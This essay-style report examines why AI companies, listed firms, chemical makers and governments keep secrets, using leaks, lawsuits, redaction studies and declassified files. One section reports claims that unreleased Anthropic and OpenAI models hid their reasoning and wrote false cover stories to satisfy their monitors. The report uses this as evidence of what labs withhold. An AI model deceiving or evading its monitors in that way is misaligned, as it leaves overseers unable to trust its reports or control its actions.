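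The agreements also drew the attention of Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, wrote to Altman that OpenAI seemed to put commercial success ahead of transparency and safety. They also repeated an accusation, which their letter did not establish, that he had withheld information from the company's board. The board removed him in 2023, but he returned with mostly new directors. Directors owe the company loyalty and confidentiality, so if the accusation was true, none of the three more respectable purposes would readily explain why he withheld information from them.

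Google faced a similar dispute two years later. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military work and criticised the company publicly, although her contract banned her from ever doing so. Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori's main objection was to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. The companies signed it in 2021 and the press has covered it ever since, so she was objecting to something that Google's competitors, foreign governments and the public already knew about.

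Google told its British staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and it removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts. Employees want it removed from old contracts too. If Google never means to use the clause, it would lose almost nothing by deleting it, while keeping it might still discourage critics. An employee told the Post that even an unenforceable clause was there "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Liguori had been prepared for Google to fire her, but thought a lawsuit from a company worth trillions of dollars was a different kind of risk.

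### The Right to Warn letter

About two weeks after Piper's first report, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various kinds of harm are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with the public. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of those, including all four who still worked there, signed anonymously.

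The signatories revealed no particular secret, so the letter is weak evidence about any single decision. It is more useful for its requests to the companies. The signatories wanted an end to agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted employees to be free to speak to the public as long as they protected trade secrets, but agreed that employees should use a proper anonymous channel first, once one existed.

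This is close to the confidential-reviewer test. A company that feared only its competitors could accept most of these terms, though it would have some commercial reason to resist the last, which is not to punish people who publish confidential information after other channels have failed.

OpenAI told reporters that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) also quotes the company citing an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Both are internal, and the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. A better internal hotline would not change that.

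They also explained that ordinary whistleblower protection was little help, because it covers illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them involved no lawbreaking. The 2016 exception to trade secret law has the same gap.

### Unfavourable research at OpenAI

In 2025 Wired reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. At least two members of the company's economic research team had left, partly for this reason. One was Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

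An estimate of how many jobs AI might replace would not help a rival train a model or a criminal attack anyone, and it would interest a foreign government mainly as economic news. Of the four purposes, only scrutiny avoidance would give OpenAI much reason to suppress it. Futurism's *Closed Book* points to the money involved, including an agreement to pay Microsoft up to $250 billion for cloud services, and argues that bad findings could further weaken public confidence in the technology.

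beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that OpenAI denied pulling back and said it had only expanded the team's scope. Both accounts could be accurate, since a team with a broader scope may spend less time on job losses, and its managers may welcome that.

The allegation is also hard to check. Journal editors and university departments turn down papers too, often because the work is weak, and researchers are not the best judges of their own rejected papers. Outsiders would have to see the unpublished studies and judge whether OpenAI held negative ones to a higher standard than positive ones. The DeepMind reports are stronger evidence because several scientists described the kinds of paper that managers had stopped.

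### Models that only the labs can use

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than any they have released, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. They were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

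Neither company disputed this in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

Companies normally have a better model than the one they sell, because they have to test a model before releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI also did not hide that these models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. But the public learned how badly the controls were working only because employees told a reporter.

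Hazard control is a good reason not to sell such a model and to withhold the exact tricks it used to get around its safeguards, but a poor reason to withhold the fact that the safeguards fail. A criminal without access to the model could do nothing with that fact. Other labs training similar models could use it to protect themselves, so a company that cared only about the hazard would want them to know.

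Commercial secrecy explains why neither company describes how it trained these models, but not why they are silent about the control problems, which a rival with a model of similar strength has probably already encountered. Counterintelligence explains why the companies would not say where they keep the weights or who can use them. But a spy would gain nothing from learning that a stolen model might be uncontrollable, and might even be put off stealing it.

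A wish to avoid scrutiny explains the companies' silence about failed controls better than the other purposes do. Anthropic has recently sold shares to the public, OpenAI has been preparing to, and Mills reported that the problem could significantly slow the AI boom. The companies also face Farrell and Gibbons' problem of two audiences, because a precise account of the tests could disappoint both investors and regulators.

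The companies' leaders have warned publicly about the pace of AI development, though. Altman endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on it. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, whose job is to make models behave as intended, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". A company determined to avoid scrutiny would not let senior staff write that. But these warnings are general, and a regulator could do much more with a figure for how often a particular model had escaped its controls.

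If the labs decided to keep their best models for themselves permanently, their motives would be even harder to tell apart. A lab could truthfully cite the danger and also gain a large advantage, because it would be the only company able to use the model to write its software or improve its next product. It would also have to tell the public less, because California's law requires a published report on a model only when the developer releases it. The Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A lab that believed this would let outside experts examine even the models it never intended to sell.

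### xAI's training data in court

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried to convince a judge that its secrecy deserves legal protection. A California law known as AB 2013 has required companies since 1 January 2026 to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. In January xAI asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. It said that the law gave competitors "a roadmap" to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

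xAI made three constitutional claims, which AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists. One was that California was taking its property without compensation, because a trade secret loses its value once it is public. That claim needs a real secret. The others were that the law forces the company to speak and that it is too vague. A company could make either of those about facts that all its competitors already know, so they tell us nothing about why xAI wants to keep quiet.

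California had presented the law as a way to inform consumers. Its answer to the trade secret claim is largely that the law demands little, since a developer has to publish a summary but can keep the data itself private. The summary must cover, among other things, how the developer cleaned or processed its data, and a detailed answer might help a rival. It must also state whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, which would tell a rival almost nothing.

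On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, Reuters). California could therefore keep enforcing the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains that Bernal decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and left open whether the law is constitutional. AI Law Wiki therefore overstates the decision when it calls it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, much of the litigation still lay ahead, including an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

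Bernal did not rule on xAI's motives, and a company can sincerely believe in a claim that fails. The breadth of xAI's request is more informative. The company asked the court to bar California from enforcing any part of the law against it, including the parts that would reveal little to a rival. That is weak evidence that it had some reason besides protecting its recipe, because lawyers usually ask for as much as they can.

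### How leaks and lawsuits distort the picture

Leaks come mostly from discontented people. A researcher at DeepMind told the Financial Times that not being able to publish is "a career killer". That is a good reason to be angry, but it also gives the researcher a personal stake in the story. Colleagues who thought the same rules sensible had no reason to talk to a reporter. Wired's four sources and most of the Right to Warn signatories were also unhappy with their companies. Axios had many more sources, but we know only that they were familiar with the internal debates and that some worked elsewhere.

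Leaks are also selective. An employee who thinks a company is hiding a danger may tell a reporter. An employee who knows a valuable training method is more likely to take it to a better-paid job, where nobody will write about it. Suppose a lab keeps 900 secrets to protect its business and 100 to avoid criticism, and reporters learn of 1% of the first group and 30% of the second. The public would hear of 9 commercial secrets and 30 embarrassing ones, and would conclude that the lab mostly hides embarrassments, though it actually keeps nine times as many commercial secrets.

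Agreements that forbid criticism have the opposite effect, because they keep some embarrassing facts from coming out. Piper heard from former OpenAI employees only after some of them had refused to sign or had decided to risk speaking. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so we cannot estimate how common any purpose is by counting leaks. A leak can show that a particular purpose influenced a particular decision. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, show that the company was acting partly to avoid scrutiny.

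Lawsuits give a selective picture for a different reason. A company that complies with a disclosure law leaves no court record of its reasons, and neither does one that withholds something nobody asks for. Companies also argue the grounds that judges recognise, so a company that wants both to protect a trade secret and to avoid embarrassment will plead only the trade secret.

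## Studies of why companies redact information

Accounting researchers can study a more even sample of company secrets than reporters get from leaks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to publish their important contracts but lets them black out some details. Researchers can collect thousands of these filings, see which companies withheld something, and check how those companies performed afterwards.

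Researchers usually contrast two motives for redaction. A proprietary cost is the harm a company suffers when rivals use what it discloses, and hiding information to avoid that harm is commercial secrecy. An agency cost arises when managers serve themselves at the shareholders' expense, for example by concealing a failing division to keep their jobs. Scrutiny avoidance also includes secrecy that shareholders may want, such as a lab hiding a safety failure from regulators, which a study designed to detect disloyal managers would miss.

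Researchers usually can't read the redacted text, so they apply the bad-news test to the company's later results. Its profits should hold up if it was protecting a good product from rivals, and its results should be disappointing if its managers were covering something up.

### Blacked-out contracts

Until 2019 a company that wanted to redact a contract had to apply to the SEC. It filed the full text privately, marked each omission in the public version and explained why investors did not need the missing details. The SEC usually agreed, and lawyers charged roughly $5,000 to $20,000 for the paperwork, according to Saavedra (2023), in *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*

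*Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006), an early study, examined which companies redact information and how the market responds. Companies in competitive industries redacted more, which suggests that they feared rivals. Companies that were losing money also redacted more, and may have been hiding bad news. When a company redacted, its shares traded less, and dealers charged more to protect themselves against better-informed traders. Investors evidently noticed that they knew less, but their reaction does not show what the company was hiding.

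Stock market listings give clearer evidence, because researchers can follow a newly listed company for years. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) summarises a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that listed between 1996 and 2011. About 40% redacted at least one contract. These companies tended to be young, to spend heavily on research and to have venture capital backing. Shares in a new listing usually rise on the first day, by about 21% on average, which means that the company sold them too cheaply. The rise was about seven percentage points larger for companies that redacted, so a company that sold $100 million of shares gave up roughly $7 million more if it redacted than if it disclosed everything.

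A company might pay that price to hide either a trade secret or an unfavourable contract. But over the next three years the redacting companies had higher profits and faster sales growth than others in their industries, and their insiders sold their own shares more slowly. Managers who knew they were hiding bad news would have had reason to sell quickly. Commercial secrecy is therefore the better explanation for the group as a whole, though a minority of the companies may still have been hiding bad news.

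Bao, Kim and Su looked for the minority of companies that redact to hide bad news. They used short selling, in which investors borrow shares and sell them in the hope that the price will fall. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that companies that asked to redact when short sellers were unusually active later had poor profits and share returns, while those that asked when short sellers were quiet did well. Apparently the first group was hiding bad news and the second was protecting something valuable, although both made the same kind of request to the same regulator. But short sellers are often right about weak companies, so some of the poor results may have been unrelated to what the companies redacted.

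#### Secrets kept for someone else

Saavedra read 2,204 loan agreements that listed companies signed between 1995 and 2012. In 73% of them, the company had withheld something, usually by putting the lender's fees in a separate, unpublished letter. Fewer than 1% had asked the SEC for permission.

Saavedra then obtained seven of the confidential letters, six from the SEC's public database and one from a bankruptcy case. The fees in them averaged 1.11% of the loan per year, on top of an average interest margin of 2.80% for the whole sample. On a $100 million loan, investors could see about $2.8 million of annual cost but not the other $1.1 million. Seven letters are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that the hidden part could be large.

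Borrowers that paid unusually high interest or had no credit rating were more likely to withhold the fees, perhaps to hide signs of weakness. But the lenders also seem to have wanted the fees kept from their other borrowers, who might have asked for the same terms. In that case the motive is commercial, and the borrower hides the fees from the bank's other customers on the bank's behalf. An AI company that stops naming its cloud supplier, as OpenAI did in 2025, might likewise be keeping a supplier's secret.

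### When the rules change

A change in accounting rules can reveal what companies had been hiding. If a company earns a good profit on paint, loses money on plastics and reports the two businesses together, investors see one mediocre figure. Until the late 1990s, American rules gave managers considerable freedom to combine businesses like this. A new standard, SFAS 131, then required companies to report their businesses as managers organised them internally.

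Companies also had to restate earlier results on the new basis, so the same year had two sets of results. Berger and Hann (2003) compared them to see what the old version had left out. The newly revealed businesses had been performing poorly. In their 2007 study, the companies that had hidden businesses with low profits for their industry were those with serious agency problems. Fear of rivals doesn't explain this well, because rivals have less reason to enter a business they know is unprofitable.

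Botosan and Stanford (2005) examined the same rule change and came to the opposite conclusion. According to *The Impact of the Management Approach on Segment Reporting*, they found that the hidden businesses were in less competitive industries, and took this as a sign that companies were protecting their position, since a company with little competition would not want to draw attention to its market.

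Boone and colleagues, however, had interpreted redaction in *more* competitive industries as a sign of fear of rivals in their study of listings. If secrecy in both more and less competitive industries counts as evidence of commercial motives, we cannot infer much about motive from the level of competition. Models of disclosure predict both patterns, so theory does not settle the matter either. Berger and Hann's evidence is more useful because it concerns what the companies had hidden, whereas Botosan and Stanford's concerns the industries they operated in.

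Forced disclosure also makes it possible to test directly whether disclosure does the damage that companies predict. *Proprietary Costs, Agency Costs, and the Heterogeneity in the Economic Consequences* does this for companies that had lobbied over the segment rules, examining what happened to their profits once they had to reveal more. If a company warned that rivals would exploit its figures and its profits then held steady, either the warning was mistaken or the company had another reason for giving it.

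#### Changes in trade secret law

The changed-threat test needs a change that affects only the threat from competitors. One example is the adoption by American state courts of a doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge stop a departing employee from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the old employer's secrets. Once rivals can no longer learn a secret by hiring people, public filings become more valuable to them. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies responded by naming fewer of their customers, especially in industries that new competitors could easily enter. Because state courts adopted the doctrine at different times, the researchers could compare companies in states that had adopted it with companies in states that had not, which makes a coincidence less likely.

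*The effects of proprietary information on corporate disclosure and transparency* (Glaeser, 2018) used the gradual spread of a different law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, to study how trade secrecy affects disclosure. Companies that came to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information but volunteered more information of other kinds. So a company with real commercial secrets can still be open about the rest, as the partial-release test assumes. This is some of the best evidence that commercial secrecy leaves a recognisable pattern in what companies disclose.

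#### What happened when the SEC stopped checking first

In 2019 the SEC stopped requiring companies to ask permission before redacting information from their filings. They may now redact details that are unimportant to investors and would help competitors, if they mark the redactions and state that both conditions hold. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that companies redacted more often after the change.

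The rise in redactions alone proves little, since companies will also make more legitimate redactions when redacting becomes easier. But insider trading around the redacted contracts also became more pronounced. Insiders can profit only from information that would move the share price, so at least some of the details that companies had certified as unimportant probably mattered to investors.

### Confidentiality claims for chemicals

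Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies that send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about their chemical products can claim parts of it as confidential business information. For decades they could often do so by ticking a box. They faced no penalty for a false claim, while an EPA employee who wrongly released the information could face criminal charges.

*Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarises a 1992 report that EPA commissioned on confidentiality claims made from 1979 to 1990. Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group that wanted less secrecy, but the report was written with access to EPA's internal records. Until 1982 a company had to justify its claims about a new chemical when it made them, and about 70% of notices claimed the chemical's identity as secret. EPA then dropped the requirement, and by 1990 the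 figure was 92%. Companies may also have made more claims because they learned that nobody checked. In 2009 GAO, Congress's audit office, put the share of new-chemical notices with some confidentiality claim at about 95%.

A high rate of confidentiality claims for new chemicals is easy to defend, because rivals would want to know what a company is about to sell. Confidentiality claims about health risks are more suspicious. Companies must notify EPA when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. In 1983–85, between 15% and 18% of these notices contained a confidentiality claim, and by 1990 the share was 48%, although the law did not allow companies to keep health and safety studies secret.

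In 1990 EPA challenged all the confidentiality claims in a batch of health and safety submissions, and the companies withdrew or narrowed every one. One company had hidden its own name and the chemical's because its study had found a "highly unusual" health effect, and it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" while it did more research. The report concluded that companies were apparently relying on these claims to avoid embarrassment. EPA's 100% success rate somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a company may abandon a legitimate claim that isn't worth a lawyer's time, and EPA had chosen the type of document in which secrecy was hardest to justify.

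Companies claimed trade secrets far less often under another law that EPA administers. In 1988 they submitted more than 70,000 forms to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution, and made trade secret claims on 23 of them, or 0.03%. That law required a justification with each claim and a senior official's signature, and set penalties for lying. It also limited claims to a few kinds of information, and the public could see what a company had withheld. Emissions figures are less sensitive than the formula of a new product, which accounts for some of the difference. But companies claimed secrecy for more than half of their filings under the chemicals law, and sensitivity alone can't explain so large a gap.

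In 2010 EPA began refusing to keep a chemical's identity secret in a substantial-risk notice if the chemical was already on the public part of EPA's own list of chemicals, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2010). Some companies had been claiming these publicly listed names as secrets, although a rival might not have known that a particular company was working with the chemical. EPA then announced that it would review claims that a chemical's identity was secret in all health and safety studies when companies submitted them. By March 2011 it had revealed the chemicals in 42 studies.

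#### After the 2016 reform

In 2016 Congress made review of confidentiality claims routine. Companies must justify most claims when they make them. EPA must review claims about the identity of chemicals already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification, which it selects by taking every fourth submission. This sampling is useful for research because reviewing only suspicious claims would turn up many bad ones but reveal little about the rest.

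EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 10,693 final decisions for cases that arrived between June 2016 and April 2025. EPA approved the company's claims in full in 6,483 cases, denied them in full in 3,042 and denied them in part in 1,168, so it rejected at least part of the claims in 39% of its decisions. Companies withdrew their claims in another 573 cases.

The rate at which EPA denies chemical companies' secrecy claims has varied so much that it must depend on the reviewers as well as the companies. For cases that arrived by June 2019, National Law Review's *EPA publishes TSCA CBI review statistics* gives 523 full approvals and 5 full denials. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that EPA had justified 608 approvals with the same sentence. By January 2021, EPA had denied 602 claims in full and approved 882, but this doesn't mean that about two in five of the secrets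 were illegitimate. Companies can't have become that much less honest in a year and a half. EPA may have changed its standards, or dealt with the easy cases first. A denial can also mean just that the company filled in the form badly, which is no evidence of its motive.

Under the 2016 law, most claims also expire after ten years unless the company requests an extension and justifies the claim again. The first claims reached that limit on 22 June 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). In *EPA prepares for TSCA CBI sunset amid industry concerns and litigation*, Steptoe expects the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. This will be a large-scale version of the expiry test. If companies let claims about old products lapse but fight to renew claims in health studies, it will be hard to believe that fear of competitors is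 their main reason for secrecy. Some companies will forget to renew, so a lapse is weaker evidence than a renewal.

### Applying these methods to AI companies

Forced disclosure would be the most informative method for studying secrecy at AI companies. Berger and Hann could identify a motive because companies had to reveal facts about a year they had already reported on. An equivalent AI rule would make each lab publish every dangerous-capability test it had run on models already on sale, including tests left out of its original reports. Researchers could then check whether the omitted results were worse than the published ones. California's training data law allows a similar comparison for datasets, but only if a developer says more about older models than it did before. To test developers' warnings about trade secrets, researchers would also need to measure harm, for example by how quickly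 rivals matched a company's next model after the disclosure.

A rule requiring companies to justify their redactions would need a regulator willing to enforce it. Under California's SB 53, developers choose their own redactions and state the grounds. Companies have worked this way with the SEC since 2019, and redaction increased there. California's attorney general could copy the EPA by examining every fourth redaction and recording the stated ground, the type of information, and whether the company defended the claim or dropped it. Because the EPA's results varied so widely, two reviewers should judge each redaction independently, and the state should publish how often they disagree.

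Researchers could also compare the published version with the unredacted original that SB 53 requires developers to keep, as Saavedra's fee letters allowed. Raters who did not know which passages the company had redacted would score each one for how sensitive it was and how bad it made the company look. The researchers would then compare passages of equal sensitivity. Suppose a lab redacts 30% of its unfavourable passages and 15% of its favourable ones. With 20 passages of each kind, the standard error on that 15-point gap is about 13 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to about 6 points and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The same lawyer usually reviews all the passages in a report, so their redactions aren't independent. Researchers would therefore need more than 100 of each, and few labs have written enough.

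A rule like the one for hedge funds would supply such comparisons automatically. These funds must regularly list their shareholdings, but the SEC can let them omit some temporarily. When that permission expires, or if the SEC refuses it, the fund must publish the missing holdings. A similar rule for AI safety reports would make developers publish each redacted passage after a fixed period unless they could show that the danger remained. Ten years, the period for chemicals, would be far too long for most training methods.

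Findings about listed companies may not hold for AI labs. The studies sample hundreds or thousands of companies, but there are only a handful of frontier labs. Most of the studies also use profits or share prices to classify news as good or bad, and investors and managers mostly agree on what is good by those measures. There is no such agreement about the results of AI safety tests. Contracts filed with the SEC would also contain little information about whether a lab's model is safe.

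The accounting studies also leave out hazard control and counterintelligence as reasons for secrecy. When fear of rivals does not explain a redaction, accounting researchers can reasonably suspect that managers were hiding something, because details of a loan fee or a plastics division would not help a terrorist. An AI safety report can contain details that would, so researchers who found that a lab had redacted something of no value to rivals would still have to ask a biosecurity or security expert whether it was dangerous before concluding that the lab was avoiding scrutiny.

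## Government secrets whose purpose later became known

Accounting researchers can rarely read what a company blacked out, but governments eventually open many of their secret files. Anyone can then compare the contents with the reason officials gave for withholding them.

### The air crash behind the state secrets privilege

On 6 October 1948 an engine of an American B-29 bomber caught fire during a flight to test secret electronic equipment, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

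The Air Force first refused to release the documents because its regulations kept all accident reports from outsiders, a reason unrelated to the equipment. When the trial judge ruled that this was not enough, Thomas Finletter, the Secretary of the Air Force, added that the plane had been on a secret mission. The service's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the survivors testify about everything except classified matters.

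The judge then asked to read the documents himself. The government refused, so he treated the negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him, but the Supreme Court did not. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges should accept a secrecy claim if there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. They should then not insist on an examination of it, "even by the judge alone, in chambers". Vinson found the danger obvious because the plane had been testing secret electronics. He also held it against the widows that they had not questioned the survivors. The widows later settled for $170,000.

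Government lawyers have relied on the ruling ever since to keep evidence out of court under what is now called the state secrets privilege. The Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* reports five formal uses between 1953 and 1970 and 50 between 1970 and 1994.

In 1996 the Air Force opened its accident reports from before 1956. Four years later Judith Palya Loether, who had been seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, bought a copy of the report online. She wanted to learn about his secret work but found almost nothing about it. She did learn that maintenance supervisors had not fitted heat shields meant to reduce the risk of engine fires. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the fire was in engine 1, and the crew shut down engine 4 by mistake.

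Many people have concluded that the Air Force invented the security claim to hide its negligence, and some of the evidence supports them. The Air Force made the claim only after its first argument had failed. It also failed the confidential-reviewer test by refusing to show the report to a judge in private, and it could have blacked out the few lines about the mission.

But the survivors knew about the fire and the wrong engine, and a government determined to hide negligence would hardly have offered them as witnesses. Harmon had also argued that crews would admit mistakes more freely if investigators kept their statements private. He was asking for protection from scrutiny, but for a respectable reason, like the one for keeping a committee's deliberations private. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Herring v. United States*, the Supreme Court later recognised a privilege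 for such accident reports. The department also points out that government lawyers in *Reynolds* had spent most of their argument on a much broader claim, that officials could withhold whatever they thought the public interest required, and only a few pages on military secrets.

The most likely explanation is therefore that the Air Force wanted to keep all its accident investigations out of court, whatever they contained, and that military secrecy was the argument that won. Finletter and Harmon may well have believed that argument, but it was not the main reason for withholding the report, since the Air Force would also have withheld a report on a crash with no secret equipment on board.

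#### Why the courts did not reopen the case

Loether and the other families asked the Supreme Court in 2003 to correct its ruling, and the justices refused without explanation. The families then sued in Philadelphia, arguing that the government had won by defrauding the court. A district judge dismissed the suit, and a unanimous three-judge appeals panel upheld the dismissal in *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005).

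Aldisert set a very demanding standard because courts want their final judgments to stay final. The families had to show that an officer of the court had committed an intentional fraud that was aimed at the court and deceived it. Since they accused Finletter and Harmon of lying under oath, they also had to show that the two men's statements could not be read as true. Finletter had sworn that disclosing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The families took "its" to mean the secret equipment, which the report barely mentioned. Aldisert thought it more natural to read the word as meaning the B-29, which the report discussed at length. The widows' lawyers had read it that way in their brief to the Supreme Court.

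The appeals judges therefore decided only that the sworn statements could have been true, so their ruling is not evidence that security was the Air Force's real reason for withholding the report. In the government's favour, Aldisert noted that investigators had named the squadron running the project and recorded that it needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. He thought it nearly impossible to know, fifty years later, which such details would have interested a Soviet spy. The district judge thought an account of the B-29's faults and their remedies could also have helped an enemy.

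### A memorandum that gave the real reason

Officials seldom write down that they are classifying something to avoid criticism, but Colonel O. G. Haywood did. Doctors in the wartime American nuclear programme had injected hospital patients with plutonium to measure how much the body retained, generally without telling them what it was. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, had just taken over the programme when Haywood wrote on its behalf to Dr H. A. Fidler at its Oak Ridge office on 17 April 1947. Haywood wanted no document released that mentioned experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and he told Fidler to classify documents about such work as secret.

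The memorandum became public in the 1990s through the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton created in January 1994. The committee also traced how officials carried out the order. Its notes, published in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*, cite Fidler's remark in May 1947 that the declassification staff were interpreting "human experiment" very strictly. The staff counted as experiments both routine checks on plant workers who might have received too much radiation and known accidents in which plutonium had entered someone's body. The order therefore also hid records that an injured worker would have needed to sue.

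This is much stronger evidence of secrecy meant to avoid scrutiny than the *Reynolds* report, because nobody has to infer the motive from the contents. Haywood named the harm he feared, and no foreign state or saboteur could have caused it. Yet someone who saw only the stamp on one of these files could not have distinguished it from the stamp on a bomb design.

### Who knew about the Manhattan Project

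Haywood's employer had taken over the wartime Manhattan Project, one of the most famous secrets of the twentieth century. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, claimed in 2025 that the United States had kept the project secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo is nearly right about Congress. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress authorised $800 million for the project in 1944 without realising what the money was for. But Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and his colleagues briefed seven of its 531 members that year: three leaders of the House of Representatives, including Speaker Sam Rayburn, in February and four senators in June. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into waste in military spending, had asked about the project's factories in 1943 but stopped when Stimson asked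 him to. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

He is also right that the secret did not hold against the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spies gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb and information on enriching uranium. Most acted out of political conviction. They probably saved Soviet scientists some time, but the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without them.

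However, the project's failure to stop Soviet spies does not mean its leaders didn't try. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project's security staff opened more than 1,500 leak investigations. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years to gather information about suspects. The secrecy also seems to have worked against Germany, the enemy that had prompted the project, since captured German physicists were astonished by the news of Hiroshima.

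The better evidence for Kokotajlo's suspicion is that, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the leaders put avoiding political oversight at home ahead of preventing espionage when those aims conflicted. They were also in too much of a hurry to hire selectively, and several agencies shared the work of catching spies.

Keeping the secret from Congress had some security value, because 531 politicians and their staff would probably have leaked it. But the risk of leaks does not explain why Stimson turned away Truman, whose committee could have examined the spending in confidence. Seven members were briefed because Stimson needed them to get the money approved without a debate, and they did not act as reviewers. Stimson and his colleagues need not have had anything shameful to hide, because they believed that they were racing Germany and an investigation would have slowed them down.

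### Secrecy out of habit

Steven Aftergood, who directed the Project on Government Secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, divides official secrecy into three kinds. Genuine national security secrecy protects information whose release would endanger the country, such as the design of an advanced weapon. Political secrecy is the deliberate use of classification to gain an advantage or escape accountability, as in Haywood's memorandum. Bureaucratic secrecy comes from organisations' tendency to withhold information from outsiders whether or not releasing it would do harm.

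Two of Aftergood's kinds of secrecy fit the purposes of company secrecy fairly well. Genuine national security secrecy combines counterintelligence with hazard control, and political secrecy aims to avoid scrutiny. But bureaucratic secrecy may have no purpose. Officials keep a file closed because it has always been closed, or because opening it takes work.

The American programme VENONA decoded Soviet intelligence messages and identified spies, including some in the Manhattan Project. The messages contained strong evidence against Julius Rosenberg, whom the government executed for espionage in 1953 while many people believed he was innocent. In *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), a review of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's history of government secrecy, Aftergood notes that the Soviets had known about VENONA since the late 1940s, but the public did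 not learn of it until the 1990s.

VENONA fails the prior-knowledge test because the Soviets already knew about the programme. They may not have known exactly which messages the Americans had read. That might justify the secrecy for some years, but hardly for four decades. Embarrassment cannot explain the secrecy either, because the messages would have helped the government defend its most controversial prosecution.

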